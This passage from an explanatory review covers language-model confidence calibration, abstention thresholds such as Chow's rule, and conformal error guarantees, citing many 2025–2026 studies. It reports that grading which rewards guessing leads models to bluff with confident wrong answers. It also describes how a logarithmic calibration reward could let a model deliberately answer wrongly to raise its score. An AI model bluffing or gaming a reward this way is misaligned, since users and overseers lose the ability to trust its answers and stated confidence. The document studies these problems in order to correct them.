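Here *ŷ* is the predicted age, *r* is the permitted error in years, *S*ᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. LifeEval compares the stated probability with the true probability, whereas most tests can only record whether each answer was right.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. On a straight line through these two points, confidence rises by only 0.56 points for each point of true chance, and the models switch from overconfident to underconfident at a true chance of about 66%.

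The usual explanation for the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, so it responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 50% chance on the other half, but can't distinguish the two halves. Its best policy is to state 70% every time. This is perfectly calibrated overall, but if the questions are sorted by difficulty, the model will appear 20 points underconfident on the easy half and 20 points overconfident on the hard half. The hard-easy effect therefore doesn't prove a bias towards confidence, since poor discrimination between easy and hard questions can be enough to produce it.

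Regression doesn't explain everything, because it would leave average confidence equal to average accuracy, and these models were 9 points too confident overall. Michael and colleagues suggest that models also lack relevant facts without any sign that the facts are missing, and that training on human ratings may reward an assured tone. In LifeEval, the difficulty is also visible in the question, so a model that doesn't lower its confidence when the margin shrinks from 20 years to one is failing to use information it has.

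That failure was mostly confined to chat models, meaning those that Michael and colleagues did not class as reasoning models:

| LifeEval results | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
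| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Figures that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The fifth row is a regression slope, which would be about 0 if confidence followed difficulty exactly and about 1 if confidence never changed. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it stated nearly the same confidence whatever the margin. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. Both groups predicted ages about equally well, so they differed almost entirely in how they judged their predictions.

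The reasoning models in this comparison were also mostly newer and larger, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data. *Confidence Bench* is better controlled because it tests GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, but was 0.121 at high effort. Raising effort from low to standard seems to help, with little or no gain from raising it further.

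### Stated confidence in newer models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions involve picturing objects in motion and a quarter involve precise arithmetic. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and the rest ask for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

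Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about the same as claiming certainty on every question and getting 37% of them wrong. It was one of the newest models tested, so a newer model isn't necessarily well calibrated.

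The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is fairer to compare each score with the one that would result from always stating average accuracy as the confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and a constant 82.7% would have scored 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, which shows that its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence improved on a constant by much more than Gemini's did.

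The work that agents now do is very different from answering multiple-choice questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, which they could search with tools. Each question needed two to five linked look-ups, such as finding which version of a fund's rules was in force on a given date and then what it allowed. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder, and three times with those documents mixed in with the rest of the collection.

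GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for every answer in the first condition and for 118 of its 123 answers in the second. On those answers, its average confidence was about 98, and it was right about 82% of the time. Among its answers at 90 or above, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the first condition, with an average confidence of 94.5 and an accuracy of 94.8%. In the second condition, its average confidence was 93.5 and its accuracy was 88.9%.

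The full results from the second condition also show what would happen if a reviewer checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90. The table leaves out answers without a usable confidence figure.

| Model | Answers below 90 | Errors among them | Errors at 90 or above | Accuracy at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5 of 123 | 4 | 22 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 114 | 10 | 21 | 80% |
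| Muse Spark 1.2 | 22 of 123 | 10 | 22 | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 of 118 | 14 | 9 | 89% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37 of 122 | 16 | 7 | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47 of 123 | 27 | 5 | 93% |

The rule would cover 4 of GPT-5.6-sol's 26 errors, 14 of Claude Fable 5's 23 and 27 of Qwen3.8-Max's 32. Qwen3.8-Max was less accurate than GPT-5.6-sol (74% against 79%), but only 5 of its errors would go unchecked, compared with 22 for GPT-5.6-sol. It would also need the most checks, nearly ten times as many as GPT-5.6-sol. Four out of five GPT-5.6-sol answers with a stated figure below 90 were wrong, so its low figures were informative, but they were too rare to be much use.

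Fourteen answers from three of the models had no usable confidence figure, and all fourteen were wrong. A program can easily detect a missing figure, so a checking rule should treat it as a warning and keep the answer in its statistics.

These numbers are imprecise. The three attempts at each question aren't independent, and two of the 41 questions were defective. Sánchez also found that the grading program sometimes marked right answers wrong because of their format, for example "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. Part of GPT-5.6-sol's apparent overconfidence may therefore be due to grading errors, although confident wrong answers remained common under every version of the grading.

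### One hundred open conjectures

A team may also want a forecast before the model starts work, to decide which problems are worth attempting. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, using research mathematics, where no answer key exists for the model to recall. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. It then spent about three weeks attempting them. A proof-checking program verified the solutions.

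The researchers removed 13 entries, mainly because the problem had already been solved or its statement was faulty. The average forecast for the remaining 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, a success rate of 0.103.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
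| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts were very poor as probabilities but useful as a ranking. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every problem would have scored, but their AUROC was 0.714. The success rate was 5% (3 of 61) for problems rated below 0.7 and 23% (6 of 26) for those rated 0.7 or higher. A mathematician with time for only 26 attempts would have found two-thirds of the solutions by trying the highest-rated problems first. Replacing the forecasts in each group with that group's success rate, 5% or 23%, would correct most of the calibration error.

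Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. That interval is too narrow because some problems were linked, so a single line of argument could settle two or three of them. The model reduced the only problem rated 0.9 or higher to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Khaitan and colleagues repeatedly found the same pattern, in which the model reduced a conjecture to a plausible remaining step and forecast success as if that step were already done.

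The selection of problems also inflated the overconfidence. The model chose the problems it rated highest, and when estimates are noisy, many of the highest ones are too high. Its forecasts might be less extreme for problems chosen by someone else. But people who use a model to suggest promising projects select in the same way, so they should expect results to fall short of its forecasts too.

### What the figure measures

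Stated confidence ranks answers fairly well in some of these tests and hardly at all in others. One reason may be that it reflects something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, which meant showing it to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

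Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In models that answered without reasoning first, its AUROC for correctness was only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option. That probability did not predict the choice better than it predicted correctness.

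This gap could appear even if stated confidence is a genuine estimate of correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level will have confidence that predicts abstention almost perfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer, largely independent of whether the answer is right.

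For models that reason before answering, a team may still have no better low-compute signal than stated confidence. In four of Kumaran's seven comparisons, stated confidence ranked these models' answers better than option probability did.

The worst result for stated confidence comes from an unusual task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, confidence either had no useful relation to correctness or was negatively related to it. Average confidence differed consistently and by a lot between models, so the figure was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. A team that routes requests to several models should therefore not apply one cut-off to all of them, as the different meanings of 90 in Sánchez's results also suggest.

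### A second look by the same model

Instead of asking for a figure, a checker can show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. The signal is the probability of "True" as the next word. With "False" as the only alternative, this is

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L_T-L_F)}}$$

where *L* with subscript *T* is the score for "True" and *L* with subscript *F* is the score for "False". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared this recheck with two signals available from the first pass, the average probability of the answer's tokens and the probability of the whole answer. The five models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. One question set, ARC-Challenge, covers school science and needs some reasoning. The other, TruthfulQA, is built around common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for three of the models.

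| Questions and model | Average token probability | Whole-answer probability | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Science, Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Science, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Misconceptions, Qwen 7B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Misconceptions, Phi-2 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

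On the science questions, the recheck helped Qwen 7B a lot. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions using the recheck, 33% using whole-answer probability and under 1% using average token probability. On the misconception questions, whole-answer probability predicted errors better than the recheck for both Qwen 7B and Phi-2, and it took no second pass. The recheck's AUROC on those questions was only 0.36 for TinyLlama, the smallest model, which means TinyLlama tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

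A likely explanation is that rechecking can catch a slip but not a learned misconception, which the model will apply again. The models in this experiment chose their first answers without writing any reasoning, and judging one proposed answer may reveal a mistake they missed when choosing quickly between four options. Phalod cautions that the two question sets differ in other ways too, and the results may not carry over to larger models. But the larger Gemma 3 model discussed earlier also approved most of its own incorrect answers.

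What the model sees during the recheck probably also matters. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write short logical proofs that a program could verify line by line. Models often made a faulty inference in a proof and then correctly rejected the same inference when they saw it alone. This suggests having the model recheck individual steps out of context instead of asking it whether the whole answer looks right. That would not help if the model has to reread a misleading passage during the recheck.

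### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

The way benchmarks are graded helps explain why models are overconfident. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model gets the best score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that such grading encourages models to bluff. If each wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%.

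Training can create the same incentive. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers pushes a model to guess when it is unsure. Damani and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025 called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence *c*, and receives

$$R = z-(c-z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

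$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2$$

The average score is highest when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*, the chance that the answer is right, and it is then *p*². If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.40. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but could make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest answer would score about −0.31 on average under the logarithmic penalty, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer scores 0.09 on average and remains the better choice. This danger may be mostly theoretical. According to *On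 the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that a model could exploit in this way, and reported no concrete evidence that it did so on practical data.

A more serious problem is that the training may improve calibration without improving discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so the hard-easy effect remained.

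Wang and colleagues trace this to the clustering of stated confidence. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's figures were below 0.5, even though many of its answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, and the training pressure on each possible figure is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Here *η*ᵢ is the model's score for writing the figure *i*, *π*ᵢ is how often it writes that figure, *u*ᵢ is the expected reward for writing it, and *J* is the average reward. If the model writes "0.2" only once in a thousand answers, training does little to make that figure more common, even if its expected reward is high. The model can reduce its average overconfidence by switching from one usual high value to another, but this doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

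Their remedy is a preliminary training stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target halfway between the success rate on that question and the attempt's own result. On a question with a 60% success rate, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the average is still 0.6. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value. It learns low confidence from its wrong answers without learning to imitate their reasoning. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five training methods across 16 benchmarks, at similar accuracy. A related method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also trains on the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning, which may give the reward more information than a single figure at the end.

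### Questions with no answer

A well-calibrated model should decline a question that nobody could answer, or at least report low confidence. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests models on many kinds of unanswerable question. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary of the results, training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining and lead it to invent answers with confidence. This is compatible with LifeEval, where reasoning models judged their chances much better, because LifeEval states the margin of error openly. A model facing an unanswerable question has to notice that something is missing, and rewarding right answers never encourages it to abstain.

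Models can abstain selectively to some extent. In every combination of model and question set in Kumaran's main experiments, they abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But abstention rates varied widely, from 6% to 83% on one hard benchmark among the four models that answered without reasoning. These models generally abstained less when the prompt had no cautionary wording. In Sánchez's audit, where the instructions required an answer and gave no credit for declining, no model abstained.

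A model's stated confidence can reveal doubt even when the model doesn't decline to answer. On the unknowable questions in *Confidence Bench*, the better models usually answered but stated about 25% confidence, the value for a blind guess. They were slightly too cautious, since they guessed right more often than that. A team that waits for the model to say "I don't know" will miss this doubt, so it has to ask for a confidence figure and decide how low is too low.

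## Setting a threshold for answering, abstaining or checking

The confidence below which a model should abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The same rule works for a language model that may abstain, provided that its confidence equals the probability that its answer is correct.

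### Chow's rule

Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *A* the cost of abstaining, such as the time of the person who takes over. If a right answer costs nothing, the rule follows in two lines:

$$\text{expected cost of answering}=eL,\qquad \text{cost of abstaining}=A$$

$$\text{abstain when } eL>A,\ \text{that is, when } e>\frac{A}{L}$$

Suppose a help desk loses £60 whenever the model gives a customer a wrong answer, and spends £12 when a person answers instead. The threshold is 12/60, so the model should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 20%. Releasing an answer with 0.7 confidence would cost £18 on average, more than the £12 for a person to answer, while releasing one with 0.9 confidence would cost £6.

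The table applies different cut-offs to 1,000 requests. The model assigns a confidence of 0.98 to 500 of its answers, 0.9 to 300, 0.7 to 100 and 0.5 to 100, and all four figures are calibrated.

| Answers released | Coverage | Errors released | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 120 | 12.0% | £7,200 |
| Confidence 0.7 or more | 90% | 70 | 7.8% | £5,400 |
| Confidence 0.9 or more | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | £4,800 |
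| Confidence 0.98 only | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | £6,600 |

Chow's rule picks the third row, which has the lowest cost. The threshold is a 20% chance of error, but only 5% of the released answers are wrong, because most have a chance of error well below 20%. A manager could easily confuse the two figures and, to keep wrong answers to at most 5% of those released, withhold every answer with more than a 5% chance of error. The manager would then release only 500 answers and spend £1,800 more.

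The confidence needs to be accurate only near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the cut-off is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The costs can also vary by request, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If a wrong answer about a refund costs £1,200, the threshold for refund questions falls to a 1% chance of error, and the help desk should withhold even answers with 0.98 confidence. A single cut-off therefore suits only requests with similar stakes. If the rule triggers a check instead of abstention, *A* is the cost of the check, but the formula also has to allow for errors that the check misses.

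### The curve of error rate against coverage

Moving the threshold from strict to permissive traces a curve, with coverage on one axis and the error rate among released answers on the other. The table's four rows are points on such a curve. A useless signal gives a flat line, at 12% in this example, because withholding answers at random removes the same share of right answers as wrong ones.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real curves with the curve of a signal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is *a*, the error rate of this perfect signal at coverage *c* is

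$$\text{error}(c)=\begin{cases}0 & c\le a\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{a}{c} & c>a\end{cases}$$

At 88% accuracy, a system with a perfect signal could release 88% of its answers without an error, and its error rate at 90% coverage would be 2.2% instead of the table's 7.8%. The largest share of answers any system can release at a given target error rate is its accuracy divided by one minus the target. At a 5% target, this limit is 0.88/0.95, or about 93%, so a better signal could let the help desk release up to 126 more answers than the 800 it releases now. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this limit in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* to 2,326 answers to competition mathematics problems, of which 4.3% were wrong. At a 1.5% target, no rule could release more than 97.2% of them.

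Each further cut of the same size in the error rate requires withholding more answers than the last. In the example, withholding the 100 least certain answers removes 50 errors, and withholding the next 100 removes 30. Removing another 30 requires withholding 300 more answers, 270 of which are right. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces these diminishing returns to Chow's result that the slope of the trade-off between errors and withheld answers at any point equals the threshold there.

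### Recalibration

Chow's rule goes wrong if the model claims 0.98 confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time. Recalibration corrects such figures by fitting a simple function to answers of known correctness. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number *T* before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to any score *s*, so it also works for stated confidence or agreement between samples:

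$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

When *a* is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the curve of error against coverage does not change. The help desk can use it to find which reported confidence corresponds to a 20% chance of error.

Temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence, but the practical effect is small. Suppose one question has two plausible options, with logits of 4 and 2, and another has four options, with logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The top answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. At *T* = 2 these become 0.73 and 0.71, so the second answer drops below the first. In Rabanser and Papernot's image-classification tests, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap to the perfect curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging reorders the answers.

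Some recalibration methods do harm, such as histogram binning, which gives every answer in a range of scores the same new value. The system can then only choose among those answers at random. Another approach is to train the language model for selective answering. Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) report in *SelectLLM* that this training improved abstention on three question sets while accuracy stayed high.

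### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A team that can't put a price on errors can set a target instead, such as at most 5% wrong among released answers. It could pick the most permissive threshold that met the target on past data, but that threshold may have met it by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gave an early method that allows for luck, and most later methods follow the same steps:

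1. Run the model on a calibration set, a collection of requests with known answers, and record the error signal and whether each answer is right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers *n* and the errors *k* among them.
3. Work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given those counts.
4. Use the most permissive threshold whose upper bound is below the target. If none passes, abstain on everything or relax the target.

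The standard bound in the third step, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the largest error rate *R* that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^{i}(1-R)^{n-i}\ge\delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *R*, and *δ* is the tolerated chance that the bound is too low. When none of the *n* accepted answers is wrong, the left side is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% then requires 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes at least 59 answers.

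| Errors found | Accepted answers needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These figures count accepted answers only, so a threshold that accepts half of the requests needs twice as many graded requests. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of graded questions affects how often a model answers a new kind of question. With a 10% target and 25 graded science questions, no threshold could pass, so Llama 3.1 8B answered nothing. It answered 28% of questions with 50 graded questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

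The choice of bound also affects how many accepted answers without an error are needed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula, the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)), but it requires 600 such answers, compared with 59 for the exact bound.

Grading mistakes in the calibration set can also reduce coverage. When Salem and colleagues reversed 5% of the grades at random, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and reversing 10% cut it to 9%. Most of the reversals turned right answers into apparent errors, so the thresholds became stricter. A grader that passes wrong answers would make the thresholds looser, which is more dangerous.

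### Trying several thresholds

If a team tests twenty thresholds, each with a 5% chance of passing when it shouldn't, at least one may well pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing *δ*, the allowed chance of a wrong pass, by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds and a 5% target error rate, the smallest error-free sample that passes rises from 59 to 104.

*Learn then Test* (2021) recommends a less conservative alternative called fixed-sequence testing. The team fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to permissive, tests each one at the full *δ* and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most *δ*.

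This method can stop too early, because the strictest thresholds accept the fewest answers and may fail for lack of data. This happened in one of six runs in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), although more permissive thresholds would have passed. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) therefore uses Bonferroni, which doesn't depend on the order of the tests. A team that prefers a fixed sequence should start it at a threshold that accepts enough answers to have a chance of passing.

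Lee and colleagues tested 23 candidate rules with and without a Bonferroni correction, using 15 ways of dividing their data and a very strict target of 0.5%. Without the correction, every division produced a rule that seemed to meet the target, but the selected rules exceeded it on new answers. With the correction, only five divisions produced a rule, and none of those rules exceeded the target.

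### CIC and COIN

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested the CIC method on seven open models, using the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers as the uncertainty signal. They split each question set in half at random 100 times, chose the threshold on one half and measured the error rate on the other. The table gives the results for trivia questions with the exact bound.

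| Model | Error rate, all answers | 5% target: error rate | Coverage | Splits with no threshold | 10% target: error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 | 8.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 | 9.0% | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 3.7% | 57% | 0 | 9.0% | 89% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67% | 0 | 9.2% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 | 9.1% | 83% |
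| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 | 8.6% | 52% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 | 8.6% | 57% |

The average error rates are below the target in every case but one, but coverage depends a lot on the quality of the signal. OpenChat and Qwen2.5 7B make errors at similar rates, yet at the 5% target OpenChat can answer 67% of the questions and Qwen only 39%, evidently because semantic entropy is better at separating OpenChat's errors from its correct answers.

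The exception, Vicuna 7B at 5.7%, comes from a single split, because no threshold passed in the other 99. Similarly, on commonsense questions, Vicuna 13B had an error rate of 5.5% in the 14 splits that produced a threshold. These cases don't contradict the guarantee, because finding no threshold counts as a success. But when thresholds rarely pass, those that do are likely to come from unusually lucky calibration sets. A team that finds a threshold only after several failed attempts, each with new calibration data, should distrust it.

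CIC's proof also doesn't cover the procedure that Dong and Shinnou ran. The proof divides *δ* by the number of thresholds, but the published procedure tests every score in the calibration set at the full *δ* and continues after a failure. The measured error rates are still good evidence that the procedure works on these questions.

Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN* (2026), use nearly the same method but stop at the first failure. For Qwen2.5 14B with a target error rate of 15%, the measured rate was 14.2% on commonsense questions and 12.6% on trivia. When they used only a tenth of the data for calibration, the rates fell to 13.1% and 10.2%, because a smaller sample gives a wider bound and so a stricter threshold. Instead of coverage, they report the share of right answers kept, which was 85% on the commonsense questions. This implies that the system answered at least four-fifths of those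 questions.

Strict targets often can't be met. For example, when wrong answers share the lowest possible entropy with many right ones, no entropy threshold can remove the wrong answers without also removing the right ones. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* distinguishes two reasons for failure. If the observed error rate is already above the target, the model or its signal is too weak, and more calibration data won't help. If the observed rate meets the target but its upper bound doesn't, a larger calibration set might help.

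A better signal can make a strict error target feasible. Lee and colleagues accepted an answer only when fresh attempts at the same problem agreed with it. At a 1.5% target, they accepted 76% of the mathematics answers on average, and the error rate stayed below the target in all 15 tests. The models' own confidence also ranked answers better than chance, but no confidence threshold passed at any target from 0.5% to 2%.

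### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average error rate over many requests like those in the calibration set, not to any single answer. If a system releases 1,000 answers under a 5% limit, up to about 50 may be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't identify which ones.

Individual batches can exceed the limit by chance. If the true error rate is 4%, about one batch of 100 answers in five will contain more than five errors. Some methods guarantee only that the error rate is below the target when averaged over all calibration sets. As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes, the threshold from one calibration set can be too permissive without contradicting the guarantee.

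The average error rate can also meet a target while one group of requests has a high error rate. In the earlier example of 900 easy and 100 hard requests, releasing every answer would give an overall error rate of 4.8%, which meets a 5% target, even though 30% of the answers to hard requests would be wrong. Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions to prevent this. The separate thresholds worked for their two stronger models, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B.

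The calculation also assumes the graded answers are independent. Lee and colleagues had five models answer the same 500 questions, and answers to the same question tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered samples, their 2,326 answers carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. A team that grades several answers per question should therefore count questions rather than answers when using the table of sample sizes.

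### When the requests change

A threshold's guarantee no longer holds when new requests differ from the calibration set. In the example with 900 easy and 100 hard requests, the error rate rises from 4.8% to 7.6% if 200 of the 1,000 requests are hard instead of 100, even though the model and its accuracy on each kind of request stay the same.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) introduced this problem for question answering in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on a mixture of that set and five others. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When its own probabilities were used to decide which questions it should answer, it could answer only 48% of the mixture at 80% accuracy. Using a separate error predictor raised this to 56%. Training the predictor on some unfamiliar questions helped, even when they came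 from a different source than the test questions.

Salem and colleagues ran a more recent test with a target error rate of 10%. Their calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. They had defined difficulty by the same signal that the threshold used, which might exaggerate the problem. When they repeated the test with difficulty ratings from a different model, the figures were 31% and 36%. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty cut both to 2%.

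Changing the prompt can hurt a threshold's reliability more than changing the questions. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised the error rate among answers that passed the old threshold from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought this down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference. Since a team can't easily tell in advance which edits matter, it should recalibrate the threshold after each one.

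The choice of signal affects how well a threshold works when requests change. Saeed and colleagues tested small models that choose from a list of options, as a program might when sorting customers' messages. They set thresholds for a 10% target, then applied them to nine kinds of altered requests in three runs each. With the probability of the chosen option as the signal, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests. With a learned signal that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, it exceeded the target in five. The larger Qwen3-4B exceeded it in five tests with the first signal and three with the second.

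No threshold could have helped on two unfamiliar tasks with many options, where 30% to 60% of the smaller model's most confident answers were wrong. Saeed and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee an error rate under a distribution shift that nobody has seen.

Not every shift is harmful, though. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds from one benchmark of long factual answers to another, and error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. The order of requests can also matter. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical exam questions, for example from easy to hard. At a 20% target, thresholds fixed in advance failed in all ten runs, while a method designed to hold at every point in a stream of requests failed in none.

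### Auditing the answers that nobody flagged

A team that checks only flagged answers will not notice such a failure. In the help-desk example, staff handle the 200 least certain requests and find that 80 of the model's answers (40%) are wrong. They learn nothing about the 800 released answers, of which 40 are wrong. If the team applied the 40% rate to all 1,000 requests, its estimate would be more than three times the true rate of 12%. If it assumed that staff had caught every error, it would miss a third of them.

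The bias also affects how the rule changes over time. Suppose new products double the error rate among released answers to 10%, while flagged answers are still wrong 40% of the time. The team's records would look the same as before, because the feedback comes only from flagged answers. From that feedback, the team can learn that the rule flags too many answers but not that it flags too few.

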